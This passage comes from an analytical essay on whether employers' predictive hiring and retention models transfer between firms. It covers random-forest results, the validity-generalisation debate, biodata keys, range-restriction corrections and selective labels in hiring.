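The 15.1-point gap probably overstates how much the firms differ, because it uses the highest of three predictions, and the highest of three noisy numbers tends to be too high. If the three employers were identical and each prediction had an independent error of about 10 points, the highest prediction would still exceed the one for the applicant's own firm by about 8 points on average. Calibration errors also remained after Platt scaling, with predicted and observed retention differing by an average of 4 to 6 points across tenths of the score range. The rank correlations and the AUC table don't have the upward bias that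 comes from taking the highest prediction, so they are better evidence that the models fail to transfer.

The models disagreed because the same answers could raise one model's prediction and lower another's, not because the models relied on different traits. Collaboration moved predictions the most on average across the three, by about 4 percentage points either way. When Alidaee and colleagues ranked the traits by how strongly each counted in each firm's model, the rankings correlated at 0.29. When they compared whether a given applicant's answers on a trait raised or lowered the prediction, the average correlation was −0.07.

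Emotional control is the clearest case of a trait whose link to retention differs between firms. The researchers estimated how retention differs between people whose scores on a trait are a quarter of the scale apart but whose answers on the other traits are the same. For emotional control, in the middle three of five score groups, that difference was 8 to 10 percentage points lower at the coffeehouse chain than at the clothing retailer. The researchers made 105 such comparisons across all traits, score groups and pairs of firms, and 13 showed a clear difference. Nine of those 13 relied on combinations of answers too rare in the data for much confidence. Three of the other four were for emotional control.

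### How far to trust the accuracy at home

The failure to transfer is hard to dispute, but how much accuracy was lost depends on the models' high scores on their own employers' workers, and there are reasons to doubt those scores. Logistic regression, given the same answers from the same workers, reached only 0.558 at the consumer-goods firm, 0.534 at the coffeehouse chain and 0.576 at the clothing retailer. The three other flexible methods that Alidaee and colleagues tried scored between about 0.82 and 0.88, so the gap with logistic regression isn't specific to random forests.

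Logistic regression weights each answer and adds up the results. Its poor performance means that hardly any answer predicts staying through a steady rise or fall in retention as agreement increases. Almost all the accuracy must come from curved relationships and combinations of answers. Such patterns could be real. For example, workers who are very strict about rules and workers who ignore them might both leave early, while those in the middle stay. But a jump from 0.53 to 0.89 is a lot to attribute to such patterns in a personality questionnaire.

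Flexible models can also be unstable, which accounts for some of the disagreement between the firms' models. When two models were trained on random halves of the same firm's data, their rankings correlated at only 0.376, 0.454 and 0.444 for the three firms, although each model predicted well within its own firm, with AUCs from 0.79 to 0.85. Two models of the same workforce can therefore both do well in cross-validation and still rank many applicants differently.

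But the permutation test rules out noise as the whole explanation. Alidaee and colleagues shuffled the firm labels and found an average correlation of 0.255 between the shuffled firms, with a standard deviation of 0.02 across shuffles. The real average of −0.084 is 17 standard deviations lower. The reported p-value of 0.002 is the smallest that 500 shuffles can give.

A more serious worry is that the models learned real patterns in each firm's dataset that have little to do with the workers' traits. Alidaee and colleagues assigned applications to folds at random, so information could have leaked between the training and test data, although nothing in their results shows that it did.

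Repeat applicants may have leaked information between the folds, which separated applications but not necessarily people. If somebody joined the same firm twice, gave similar answers and left early both times, the model could use one record to predict the other. This probably isn't the main explanation, because such repeats would have to be very common. With three folds, a matching record is in the training data two times in three. A model that could only match records from the same person with the same outcome would therefore need about seven records in ten to have a match to reach an AUC of 0.855.

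Shared sites are a more plausible source of leakage. For example, a supervisor at one warehouse might help 20 new workers fill in the questionnaire, so that their answers look alike. The warehouse might then lose a contract and let them all go within 90 days. Random folds would put about 13 of them in the training data and 7 in the test data. A random forest could identify the 7 by their similar answers and correctly predict that they would leave. Logistic regression would be much less able to do this, because the answers might be unusual only in combination. The pattern would not help predict who leaves at another employer or at a new warehouse of the same employer.

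Hiring date could have the same effect. If workers hired before Christmas answered a little differently from those hired in spring, and also left sooner, a model could learn to distinguish workers by the season they were hired in. Random folds mix early and late hires, but a firm using a model always applies it to people who come after those it was trained on.

The permutation test can't rule out leaks through sites or dates. Shuffling the firm labels spreads each warehouse and each month across all three artificial firms, so their models pick up some of the same quirks and their predictions partly agree. The real firms share no warehouses, so their models would not pick up the same quirks. Keeping each person's applications together in one fold, and each site's workers together in one fold, would help settle the matter. So would a separate test in which the model trains on earlier hires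 and predicts later ones.

If the clothing retailer's AUC fell from 0.914 to 0.60 under those conditions, the model would still fail at the other two firms, and other employers should still not adopt it. But its AUC would be only about 0.10 lower at those firms than at the retailer, rather than about 0.40 lower, and the original 0.914 would no longer be good evidence that the three firms suit very different people. The retailer would also have less reason to use the model.

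The failure of three random forests at other firms is weak evidence about simple scoring rules. Alidaee and colleagues report cross-firm AUCs only for the random forests, so their results don't show how well the simpler models predicted at other employers. Logistic regression had little accuracy even within a firm, but a rule that gives each answer a fixed weight is less able to fit the peculiarities of one dataset, and some scoring keys for biographical questionnaires (biodata keys) have stayed accurate at new companies.

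### Three firms and the people they had hired

With 8,119 workers, each AUC is fairly precise, but the study has only three firms from which to estimate how often models transfer between employers. Alidaee and colleagues treat the firms as fixed, so their confidence intervals apply only to these three. If models transferred between half of all pairs of employers, and the pairs were independent, a study of three firms would still find no transfer between any of them about one time in eight. Training on many employers and testing on each one left out in turn would give a much better estimate of how often models fail to transfer.

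All the models used what people said about themselves to predict whether they would last 90 days in jobs with very high turnover. The results give little indication of whether a model that uses pay, attendance and tenure to forecast resignations among long-serving staff would transfer better or worse.

Outcomes were known only for workers the firms had hired through their existing processes, and those processes may have differed. Suppose the coffeehouse chain hired irritable applicants only if they had years of café experience. Its irritable hires might well stay longer than the others because of that experience. The clothing retailer's interviewers might have ignored temperament. Emotional control would then seem to shorten stays at the coffeehouse chain and lengthen them at the retailer, even if it had the same effect on retention at both.

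The later applicants may also differ from these workers because their answers could affect whether they got the job. About three-quarters scored in the top quarter of the scale for safety at work, and two-thirds did so for following rules. If people describe themselves more favourably when a job depends on it, the same answer may not mean the same thing in the two groups. This affects the rank correlations and prediction gaps, which come from the later applicants, but not the AUC table.

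Alidaee and colleagues never observed the same worker at two firms. If the models give somebody a 35 per cent chance of staying at the consumer-goods firm and a 60 per cent chance at the coffeehouse chain, the 25-point difference comes from comparing two groups of people who gave similar answers, one at each firm. That person's own chance of staying might not change by 25 points if they took the other job. The researchers acknowledge that measuring the change would take an experiment that varied which firm applicants went to.

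## Evidence that single-company scoring can work elsewhere

Most personnel psychologists of the 1960s believed in situational specificity, so the failure in Mexico would not have surprised them. Edwin Ghiselli wrote in 1966 that a test for a given job was very likely to be more valid in one organisation than in another. He accepted that chance caused some of the variation, but he thought much of it arose because jobs with the same title made different demands.

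In 1977 Frank Schmidt and John Hunter set out the opposing view, validity generalisation. They argued that small samples, unreliable performance ratings and range restriction could account for most of the apparent differences in validity. If Ghiselli was right, every employer had to run its own study before it could trust a test.

### How one validity can look like many

Suppose a test has a validity coefficient of 0.30 at every employer, and 20 employers each check it on 50 of their own staff. Sampling error alone would spread most of their results between about 0.02 and 0.53. With 50 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.28 to be statistically significant at the 5 per cent level, so around nine of the 20 employers would find no significant validity. Those nine would probably decide that the test doesn't work for them, and a reviewer who counted the significant and non-significant results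 would conclude that validity depends on the workplace. If each employer had tested 500 people, most results would fall between 0.22 and 0.38, and practically all would be significant.

Schmidt and several co-authors (1993) later complained that believers in situational specificity had relied on significance tests to deal with sampling error. As the example shows, significance tests can lead to opposite conclusions even when the true validity is the same.

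The argument for generalisation has a gap too, which James, Demaree and Mulaik pointed out in 1986. If statistical faults cause all the variation, correcting for them will remove it, but variation that disappears after correction may still have had other causes. In later work, they showed that such faults can go together with real features of a workplace. For example, a firm that supervises people very closely may leave them little room to perform differently, which lowers the correlation between any test and performance. A statistician could correct for the narrow spread, but the firm would still get less out of the test.

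Much of this dispute concerned collections of studies that used different tests. Anyone thinking of using another company's model can learn more from studies that apply one scoring rule unchanged at many employers. Psychologists have run such studies with biographical questionnaires, usually called biodata.

### Scoring keys as early predictive models

Biodata questionnaires ask people about their schooling, habits, past achievements and opinions of themselves. An analyst builds an empirical key by giving the questionnaire to staff whose outcomes the company already knows and comparing the answers of successful and unsuccessful people. Suppose 40 per cent of a company's fast-rising managers, but only 20 per cent of its slow-rising ones, spend more than three hours a week outside work reading professional journals. That answer might earn a point. Having played in a school sports team would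 earn nothing if it were equally common in both groups. A new person's score is the total of their points.

The weights in a biodata key come from records rather than from a theory of what makes a good manager, so a key can pick up patterns specific to one company, just as a random forest can. Many psychologists expected keys to fail elsewhere for this reason. Even Hunter, who co-founded validity generalisation, wrote with a colleague in 1984 that the evidence suggested biodata keys could not be moved between organisations.

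Rothstein, Erwin and colleagues (1990), in *Biographical Data in Employment Selection*, suspected that the usual method of building scoring keys was at fault, because an analyst who selects questions at one company can't spot those that work only there. So they built a key for first-line supervisors using five groups of employers in turn. They started with 128 questions and kept one only if it predicted performance ratings and they could explain the link in terms of the job. Every scored answer had equal weight. They used data from 10,697 supervisors at 39 organisations, and 41 questions worked in all five groups.

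The researchers then tested the finished scoring key on about 11,300 other supervisors at 79 organisations. Two people who knew each supervisor's work had rated it. The key's average correlation was 0.30 with ratings of ability and 0.27 with ratings of how well supervisors carried out their duties.

The raters often disagreed, which lowers any correlation with their ratings. The averaged ability ratings had a reliability of 0.69, where 1 would mean no random error, and the duty ratings 0.64. Dividing a correlation by the square root of the reliability estimates what it would be with error-free ratings:

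0.30 / √0.69 ≈ 0.36

0.27 / √0.64 ≈ 0.34

Rothstein and colleagues subtracted the variation due to chance and found that the corrected validities had standard deviations of 0.08 and 0.10 across organisations. They also grouped the supervisors in other ways, such as by age, sex and education. The corrected validity averaged about 0.32 or 0.33 over all these analyses.

This is good evidence that a scoring key can work across many employers, but weaker evidence about single-company models, because Rothstein and colleagues had dropped questions that worked only at some employers. Also, about 8 per cent of the test sample came from employers that had helped to build the key. Rothstein and colleagues left it to later research to find out how well a key built at a single company would perform.

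### An oil company's key at 24 other organisations

Carlson, Scullen and colleagues (1999) took up that question in *Generalizable Biographical Data Validity Can Be Achieved Without Multi-Organizational Development and Keying*. They studied a questionnaire for managers that came out of a research programme at Standard Oil of New Jersey.

 

Three of the five, Schmidt, Rothstein and Erwin, had also worked on the supervisors' key. Erwin worked for the consultancy Richardson, Bellows, Henry, whose technical reports describe both questionnaires, so a replication by outsiders would be useful.

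The oil company's programme began in 1955 with 443 of its managers. The researchers scored each manager's success from rank, age and length of service, and also used committees' judgements of how high each would eventually rise. In 1972 and 1973, psychologists from the programme picked out the questions that had predicted these outcomes and reworded them for job candidates. They kept a question only if at least one of its answers was significantly linked to success and they could give a sensible reason for the link. The final set had 196 questions.

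They first tested the key on another 1,745 managers at the same company, who had answered the questions early in their careers. The company had never used the scores in decisions about these managers, so the scores could not have affected their careers. The correlation between the scores and later success was 0.52.

Carlson and colleagues then studied 7,334 managers and professionals in 24 other organisations, including banks, insurers, hotels, a coal-mining business and a maker of bakery products. About half the sample worked in banking. The researchers measured career progress by pay in most organisations, and by job grade or management level in the rest. Because older people have usually had more time to advance, they removed the part of each person's progress that years of work would predict. The average correlation was 0.48, slightly below the figure at the oil company.

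Corrections for an imperfect criterion and for differences in the spread of scores raised the average to 0.53. The corrected results had a standard deviation of 0.068 across organisations, and chance alone would have produced about 0.048. Subtracting the variance due to chance from the total variance leaves a true standard deviation of about 0.05.

To turn these figures into a range, Schmidt, Viswesvaran and colleagues (2017), in *A Failed Challenge to Validity Generalization*, give the usual formula. Nine in ten true validities should be above the mean minus 1.28 standard deviations:

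0.53 − 1.28 × 0.05 ≈ 0.47

Adding instead of subtracting gives 0.59, so about eight employers in ten should have a corrected validity between 0.47 and 0.59. The equivalent range for actual pay and rank is roughly 0.42 to 0.54. An employer would hardly notice the difference between the two ends of this range. If scores and career progress both follow bell curves, about 64 per cent of managers with above-average scores have also made above-average progress at the low end, and 68 per cent at the high end.

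The estimate of spread is uncertain because it comes from 24 organisations, the smallest of which supplied only 37 people. But even if the true standard deviation were 0.10, twice the estimate, nine in ten employers would still have a corrected validity above 0.40.

### Managers who had already been promoted

The managers at the 24 organisations answered the questions after their careers had advanced. One question asked for the highest level they could reach in a major company, with options from a non-supervisory job to president. A vice-president is unlikely to choose "supervisor", while a 22-year-old applicant's answer reflects ambition and perhaps confidence. Some of the correlation could therefore come from promotions that changed people's answers. Promotion is less likely to affect what people report about their marks at school, although they may remember those marks as better than they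 were.

The corrected validity was 0.33 for people in their twenties and 0.49 for those in their thirties. It was 0.51 for people with five to nine years' service and 0.62 for those with more than ten. Carlson and colleagues think that talent takes years to show up in rank. That is plausible, but the same pattern would appear if people's success had shaped their answers.

Carlson and colleagues' best reply to the hindsight objection is the earlier test at the oil company, where people answered the questions before they rose. Hindsight can't explain much of the 0.52 found there. But that company built the key, and the tests at other companies all used people whose careers were already under way. No test followed newcomers at a second company to see whether their answers predicted who rose. If hindsight inflated the 0.48, the key lost more of its predictive power at other employers than the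 drop from 0.52 suggests.

Applicants may also answer differently from staff. The more than 15,000 applicants who had taken the questionnaire averaged 22.1 points, against 18.7 for the managers in the study. The applicants may have answered in ways that made them look better. Managers at the firms suggested instead that the applicants were better than many current employees.

Another objection to the criterion is that employers decide promotion and pay. A key that predicts them might identify capable managers, or just the sort of people senior managers like to promote. One question was about membership of school teams, social clubs and fraternities. If 25 employers all favoured people from the same backgrounds, a key could transfer perfectly by predicting that preference.

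Carlson and colleagues defend the criterion by arguing that a manager's rank reflects many people's decisions over many years, rather than one supervisor's opinion at one time. The people who choose who fills senior posts tend to be experienced, and they have reason to be careful because mistakes are expensive. The researchers assume a reliability of 0.9 for promotional progress and 0.5 for supervisors' ratings.

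Averaging over many decisions removes one boss's whims but leaves any preference that the bosses share. The figures for women suggest that shared preferences mattered. Women with more than 25 years' service had made less progress, relative to their organisations' averages, than men with five to nine years. The key's corrected validity was 0.35 for women and 0.53 for men. Carlson and colleagues attribute the gap to women's careers having varied too little for the key to predict much, and they acknowledge assuming that promotions reflect merit. That assumption hardly matters if an employer only wants to forecast promotions, but it needs to be true if the employer wants to find its best future managers.

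### How much validity varies in general

Results this stable are not typical of selection research. Schmitt and co-authors (1984) reviewed published validity studies and found that a good deal of variation remained after they allowed for sample size. Cortina (2003) concluded that statistical faults typically explained only about 22 per cent of the variance between studies. Carlson and Ji (2011) reviewed meta-analyses and reported that 73 per cent of the standard deviations were above 0.05, the value for the oil company's key.

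Tett, Hundley and Christiansen (2017), in *Meta-Analysis and the Myth of Generalizability*, examined 741 sets of pooled results from 24 articles. Within narrower subgroups of studies, the unexplained variance fell by an average of 73 per cent, which roughly halves the standard deviation. Only 4.6 per cent of the 741 sets met a strict standard for generalisability. They argue that estimates usually become precise only when the subgroups are so narrow that the result is hard to call general.

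Schmidt and colleagues replied that nobody should make the claim this objection disputes, that the average validity holds everywhere. Validity generalisation requires only that most or all of the range of validities be positive and useful.

The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. The direction of a relationship can generalise even when its size does not, and several psychologists have settled on this middle position. For example, Brown's 1981 study of life insurers found that one biodata questionnaire predicted sales performance across 12 companies, but worked better in the group with better personnel practices. A positive correlation of uncertain size is enough for an employer that only wants to rank applicants, but estimating how many extra good hires a test will bring also requires knowing the size.

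How safe it is to assume even the direction depends on the tool. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, give both averages and spreads for predicting overall job performance:

| Tool | Average corrected validity | Standard deviation | Value that 90% of settings should exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interviews | 0.42 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
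| Job knowledge tests | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| Empirically keyed biodata | 0.38 | 0.09 | 0.26 |
| Integrity tests | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Vocational interests | 0.24 | 0.25 | −0.08 |

Structured interviews have the highest average validity, but a cautious employer might prefer biodata because its validity is higher in the bad cases. With vocational interests, the employer can't be confident whether the correlation will be positive or negative.

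Each row also combines different tools. Two companies' structured interviews may have no questions in common, and their researchers may have measured performance differently, so some of the spread comes from differences between the tools and between the studies. Results from a single scoring key used at every company should vary less, which is one reason not to read Tett and colleagues' 4.6 per cent as the chance that a particular model will transfer.

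Sackett and colleagues found that the best predictors were generally those designed for a particular job. This doesn't imply situational specificity, because a predictor designed for one job could work at different employers. For example, a good test of accounting knowledge could work at any firm that employs accountants. Sackett and colleagues still see value in local studies, and they recommend looking for results from similar situations before relying on an average.

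### Why these keys transferred and the Mexican models did not

The oil company's key and the Mexican models differ in almost every respect, as the following comparison shows.

| | Oil company's key | Mexican models |
|---|---|---|
| People used to build it | 443 managers | 1,682 to 3,314 workers per firm |
| Inputs | 196 questions on life history and self-image, screened one by one | 42 answers to a standard questionnaire |
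| Scoring | Points for answers, combined in one score | Random forest |
| Jobs | Management | Warehouse, coffeehouse and shop work |
| Criterion | Pay or rank, allowing for years of work | Still employed after 90 days |
| Accuracy at home | Correlation of 0.52 | AUC of 0.855 to 0.914 |
| Accuracy elsewhere | Correlation of 0.48 | AUC of 0.473 to 0.514 |

None of these studies changed one feature at a time, so any explanation of why their results differ is an inference. Sample size is the easiest explanation to dismiss, because the scoring key that transferred was based on far fewer people.

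Carlson and colleagues give much of the credit to screening. To be kept, a question needed both a statistical link to success and a believable reason for that link, which would remove many patterns peculiar to one company's records. A site code, for instance, would fail the second test. The Mexican questions were sensible ones about behaviour at work, but the random forests could use any combination of answers that improved prediction, whether or not anyone could explain it.

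Simple scoring probably also helped, by limiting how closely the key could fit its 443 managers. Affourtit, Allen and colleagues (2022) compared scoring methods more directly in *Comparing Empirically Keyed and Random Forest Scoring Models in Biodata Assessments*. They trained a random forest on biodata from one organisation, where they had 1,410 people, and used 524 people at a second organisation only for testing. At the first organisation, the forest's validity was 0.412, compared with 0.382 for the empirical key. The forest also outperformed the key at the second organisation, but by less.

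So random forests don't always fail at a new employer. The forest in that study improved only a little on a scoring key that already worked, and most of its accuracy probably came from the same simple patterns. In Mexico, logistic regression found hardly any simple patterns, and nearly all the forests' accuracy depended on curved relationships and combinations of variables. With so few simple patterns to use, switching to simple weights would probably not have made the Mexican models work at a new employer. Their accuracy might have dropped less, but mainly because it would have been lower to begin with.

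An empirical key can be more flexible than logistic regression in one way, because it can score each answer separately. For example, it could give the most points for "agree" and fewer for "strongly agree". Building such a key at one of the Mexican firms and testing it at the other two would show whether all three share some of the curved patterns.

Similar jobs are another likely reason for the keys' success. Before building the supervisors' key, Rothstein and colleagues analysed the job at each organisation and found that ratings of its requirements correlated above 0.90 between organisations. Managers' jobs vary more, but planning work and dealing with people matter in both a bank and a coal mine. Similar jobs can't be enough on their own, though, because the coffeehouse chain and the clothing retailer hired similar people for broadly similar work, and each company's model still failed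 on the other's staff.

*Applying theory to the black box* (Speer, Siver and Christiansen, 2020) reports two field studies of what biodata scores measure, judged by their correlations with other tests. What a score measured changed with the similarity between the setting the key came from and the setting where it was used, with the criterion, and with how well the questions matched the job. For example, a key built to predict sales might give higher scores to assertive people, while one built from the same questions to predict attendance might give higher scores to cautious people. An employer borrowing a key would then need to check which traits raise the score, as well as whether the two employers are similar.

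Distance seems to matter less than one might expect. *The Cross-National Generalizability of Biographical Data* (Ducey, 2016) found that questionnaires with scoring developed in the United States remained valid in all seven groups of countries studied, for both managers and manufacturing technicians. But all of these employees worked for the same multinational, so they may have shared pay rules, appraisal forms and ideas of good performance across four continents. Separate employers may not share these, even when they are close together.

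The criterion seems to me the likeliest main reason, though the evidence is indirect.

The supervisors' key predicted performance ratings and the managers' key predicted advancement, so neither study shows that a single company's model of who will stay can work elsewhere. Employers have broadly similar reasons for promoting people, and a manager's rank reflects many decisions over many years. But whether someone is still in a job after 90 days can depend on one supervisor, one cancelled contract or one better offer nearby. Lazear's theory of skills also implies that a worker whom two firms both value may have a reason to stay at one and leave the other.

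## What is lost when outcomes are known only for people who were hired

The Mexican retention models and the biodata keys were built using only data on people whom an employer had already hired. Suppose 1,000 people apply to a company and it hires 50. A year later, the company fits a model to records of which of the 50 stayed, cross-validates it on the same 50 people, and uses it to score the next 1,000 applicants, most of whom resemble the 950 it turned away. Hiring another 50 people in the same way would add data only about the kind of people the company already hires.

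*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) recounts how Lakkaraju and co-authors described this problem of selective labels in 2017, using the example of bail. A judge who detains a defendant never learns whether that person would have returned for trial. Medical researchers knew the problem much earlier as verification bias, which *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces to a 1983 paper by Begg and Greenes. If doctors order the definitive test only for patients who already look ill, they can't tell how often a cheaper test misses the disease in everyone else.

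### How a hiring rule changes the pattern

In an invented example, 400 people apply for the same job at two firms. Experience raises a person's chance of staying by 10 percentage points, and interviewing well raises it by 40. Firm A hires anyone who has experience or interviews well. Firm B ignores experience and hires everyone who interviews well.

| Applicants | Number | Chance of staying | Hired by firm A | Hired by firm B |
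|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced, interviewed well | 100 | 70% | 100 | 100 |
| Experienced, interviewed badly | 100 | 30% | 100 | 0 |
| Inexperienced, interviewed well | 100 | 60% | 100 | 100 |
| Inexperienced, interviewed badly | 100 | 20% | 0 | 0 |

Experience and interview performance are unrelated among the applicants, but among firm A's hires they have a correlation of −0.50, an effect statisticians call collider bias. Firm A rejected inexperienced applicants who interviewed badly, so all its inexperienced hires interviewed well, while only half its experienced hires did.

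Now suppose both firms record experience but not interviews. Experience has the same effect at both firms, and only their hiring rules differ. At firm A, 60 per cent of inexperienced hires stay, compared with 50 per cent of experienced ones, so a model fitted there gives inexperienced people the higher score. At firm B, the figures are 60 and 70 per cent, so a model fitted there would give experienced people the higher score. If firm B used firm A's model, the AUC would be about 0.45.

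Firm A could avoid this mistake by recording interview scores and giving them to the model, which would then compare people who had interviewed equally well. The model would still have no outcomes for inexperienced people who interviewed badly. Interviewers also often react to things they never write down.

### Correcting the validity coefficient

Selection also lowers the validity coefficient itself, through range restriction. Personnel psychologists have a standard correction for this, which Thorndike set out in 1949:

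r_c = U·r / √(1 + r²(U² − 1))

Here r is the correlation between score and criterion among the people hired, U is the standard deviation of applicants' scores divided by that of hires' scores, and r_c is the estimated correlation among all applicants. If r is 0.25 and U is 1.5, then

r_c = 0.375 / √(1 + 0.0625 × 1.25) ≈ 0.36

A correlation of 0.25 among hires means that scores account for 0.0625 of the variance in their performance, and other things account for the remaining 0.9375. Applicants' scores are 1.5 times as spread out, so the part due to scores is 2.25 times as large, or 0.141, while the rest stays at 0.9375. Scores then account for 0.141 out of 1.078, or 13 per cent, of the variance among applicants. The square root of that gives a correlation of 0.36.

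The formula works only if the employer hired on the score alone, the relationship between scores and performance is linear across the whole range, and performance varies equally around that line at every score. The last two conditions must hold even for people whose performance nobody observed. If performance levels off below a certain score, for example, the formula will usually overstate how well the model predicts.

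Direct restriction, where the employer hires on the score alone, is exceedingly rare according to Sackett and colleagues, because employers nearly always use other information too. Psychologists have other formulas for indirect restriction, where the employer chose people partly or wholly on something else, but some of these need data on whatever else the employer used.

The formula also cannot correct a correlation whose sign selection has reversed. At firm A, the correlation between experience and staying is −0.09 among hires. Applying the formula gives −0.10, but the true correlation among applicants is +0.10.

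### How large the correction should be

Psychologists who pool many studies of a selection tool rarely know U for each study. They used to average U over the few studies that reported it and apply that average to all of them. In 2022, Sackett and colleagues argued that this practice had often made the corrected validities much too large.

The studies that reported U were generally predictive, meaning that researchers tested applicants and measured their performance later. If the employer also uses the test to choose whom to hire, the range of scores can be much narrower among those hired. But about 80 per cent of all the studies were concurrent, meaning that researchers tested current employees, who had been hired on some other basis. Choosing people by interview, for example, narrows the range of their test scores only slightly unless interview and test results are closely related. Sackett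 and colleagues calculated that the correlation would have to be about 0.70 or more to matter much, and different kinds of selection tool usually correlate below 0.50.

They therefore made no correction for range restriction where they had no sound basis for estimating it. Their estimates differ from those that Schmidt and Hunter published in 1998, partly for this reason and partly because newer data had appeared:

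| Tool | 1998 estimate | 2022 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Work sample tests | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Cognitive ability tests | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Structured interviews | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Unstructured interviews | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| Empirically keyed biodata | 0.35 | 0.38 |

Structured interviews replaced cognitive ability tests as the strongest single predictor in common use. In a later analysis of 113 studies from this century, the estimated validity of cognitive ability tests was lower still, at 0.23.

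The old figure for cognitive ability came from Hunter's 1983 analysis of a test battery used by the American government. Hunter had no applicant scores, so he pooled the scores of employees from many jobs instead, which gave a U of about 1.5. Sackett, Berry and colleagues, in *A reply to commentaries on “Revisiting the design of selection systems”*, repeated the method on a newer set of studies of similar size. They reduced the pooled standard deviation by 10 per cent, because applicants for one job vary less than workers in general, and found a U of 1.06. With that value, the coefficient of 0.25 in the worked example would rise to 0.26 instead of 0.36.

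In the main reply, *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, Oh, Le and Roth (2023) argued that the real basis for hiring can plausibly correlate as highly as 0.90 with the tool under study, that employers often hire 30 per cent of applicants or fewer, and that the correction method Sackett and colleagues relied on understates the restriction. Oh, Mendoza and Le (2023), in *To correct or not to correct for range restriction*, added that a lack of information about restriction doesn't show there was none. They would estimate the spread among applicants from national norms, adjusted downwards. Ones and Viswesvaran (2023), in *Response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection*, pointed out that the range also narrows after hiring, when firms dismiss weak performers and promote strong ones.

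Sackett and colleagues reply that they favour correction whenever the necessary information exists. They also cite Schmitt's 1984 review, in which cognitive tests had an average observed validity of 0.34 in concurrent studies, 0.30 in predictive studies where employers had not used the test to hire, and 0.26 in predictive studies where they had. They would expect this order, although the three groups of studies may have differed in other ways. In *The need for “considered estimation” versus “conservative estimation”*, Bobko, Roth and colleagues (2025) objected, among other things, to comparing corrected estimates with uncorrected ones. Sackett, Berry and colleagues (2025) published a rebuttal, *Issues in contrasting conservative and considered estimation*.

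An employer with its own predictive HR model can avoid much of this dispute if it has kept its applicants' records. It can then score everyone who applied, including those it rejected, and calculate U directly. If the model was fitted to people hired before it existed, its correlation may need little correction, in which case using a U of 1.5 from the literature would make the model look more accurate than it is. Once the employer starts hiring on the scores, U will rise and the observed correlation will tend to fall, even if the model is as good as before.

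### Why a rejected group can stay rejected

Range restriction is worse when the model's predictions determine who gets hired, because an early mistake can prevent the employer from collecting the evidence that would correct it. Suppose half of all career changers would stay at a company for a year, compared with 40 per cent of other applicants, but the company has hired only ten career changers. There is about a one in six chance that three or fewer of them stayed. If that happened, a model fitted to the company's records would predict that career changers are less likely to stay than other applicants, and the company would stop hiring them.

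Neither retraining the model every year nor checking its accuracy on recent hires would help, because the new records would contain no career changers. If eight of the ten had happened to stay instead, the company would have hired more career changers and soon found that the true rate was nearer 50 per cent. So a model that underrates a group can stay wrong indefinitely, while overrating a group tends to produce the records that correct the mistake.

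*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) makes this argument mathematically. It shows that a model trained only on accepted people can be arbitrarily far from the stable solution, which is a model that remains the best fit to the data its own use produces. In one example, everyone the model accepts has the same input and the same outcome, so their records contain no information about how the outcome varies.

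Some common ways of filling in the missing outcomes make things worse. According to *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025), some screening models predict which applicants a recruiter would choose, and others count everyone whom recruiters passed over as a failure. Both approaches supply an outcome for every applicant by assuming that the recruiters were right. Li and colleagues cite earlier work showing that such models tend to be more biased against racial minorities.

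### Interviewing people partly to learn about them

Li and colleagues (*Review of Economic Studies*, 2026) treat hiring as a problem of exploration. An employer can interview the people who look best on current evidence, or it can use some interviews to learn more about people it knows little about. They tested this on 88,666 applications to a Fortune 500 company for jobs in fields such as consulting and data science, made between January 2016 and April 2019. The company's recruiters rejected about 95 per cent of applicants on their résumés alone, and only one interview in ten led to a hire.

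The criterion was whether an applicant would be hired if interviewed, so in this study the selective labels arise at the interview stage. The researchers trained their models on 2,617 people interviewed in 2016 and 2017, and then let the models choose from the 39,947 applications that followed. They used two kinds of model. A supervised model, a form of logistic regression with an initial AUC of 0.64, picked the applicants with the highest predicted chance of being hired. An upper-confidence-bound model, or UCB, added a bonus for uncertainty:

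score = p̂(x) + 1.96 × B(x)

B(x) = √((x − x̄)′ V⁻¹ (x − x̄))

Here p̂(x) is the predicted chance of being hired for an applicant with record x, x̄ is the average record, and V measures how much the records in the training data vary around that average. The bonus is largest for applicants with unusual records. V grows as records accumulate, so the bonus for these applicants shrinks as the company interviews more people like them.

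Suppose the model uses a single characteristic, whether someone is a career changer, and gives career changers a 10 per cent chance of being hired and other people 15 per cent. If 50 of the 1,000 people the company has interviewed were career changers, the bonus is 27 percentage points for a career changer and 1 for anyone else, so career changers score 37 and the others 16. If the company had interviewed 40,000 people, 2,000 of them career changers, and the predictions were the same, the scores would be 14 and 15. The company would then have good evidence that career changers were less likely to be hired, and the model would stop preferring them.

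To compare the models with recruiters, Li and colleagues had to estimate what would have happened to applicants whom recruiters never interviewed. Their main method reweights the outcomes of people whom recruiters did interview. If recruiters interviewed one in 20 applicants with a certain record, and a model would interview them all, each known outcome counts 20 times. The results were as follows:

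| | Recruiters | Supervised model | UCB model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviewees hired (estimated for the models) | 10% | 32% | 27% |
| Interviewees who were Black or Hispanic | 9.4% | 4.2% | 24.3% |
| Interviewees who were women | 34% | 41% | 38% |

About 13 per cent of applicants were Black or Hispanic. The supervised model selected few of them for interviews, even though the researchers added the outcomes of its choices to its training data after every 100 applicants. Updating a model in this way evidently does not make it explore.

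Reweighting is sound only if recruiters sometimes interviewed the kinds of applicants the models chose, and if the recruiters had no useful information missing from the data. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives exact answers under conditions of this kind, but where decision-makers have private information, it gives only a range of possible values, and only for some measures of error. Li and colleagues make a good case that their recruiters had little private information. The recruiters never met the applicants and worked from much the same fields as the models, although they could see which university an applicant had attended, while the models had only its rank and region.

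The researchers could also test this, because the company assigned applicants to recruiters at random and some recruiters were much stricter than others. If recruiters could spot promise that the data missed, the people chosen by strict recruiters should have done better at interview than those chosen by lenient ones, but they did not.

Two other comparisons depend less on reweighting. Among people who were interviewed, Li and colleagues compared each model's top quarter with the top quarter chosen by a model of the recruiters' preferences. Among people whom only one of the two models picked, the company had hired 18 per cent of the supervised model's picks and 7 per cent of the recruiter model's. With the UCB model in place of the supervised model, the figures were 20 and 6 per cent.

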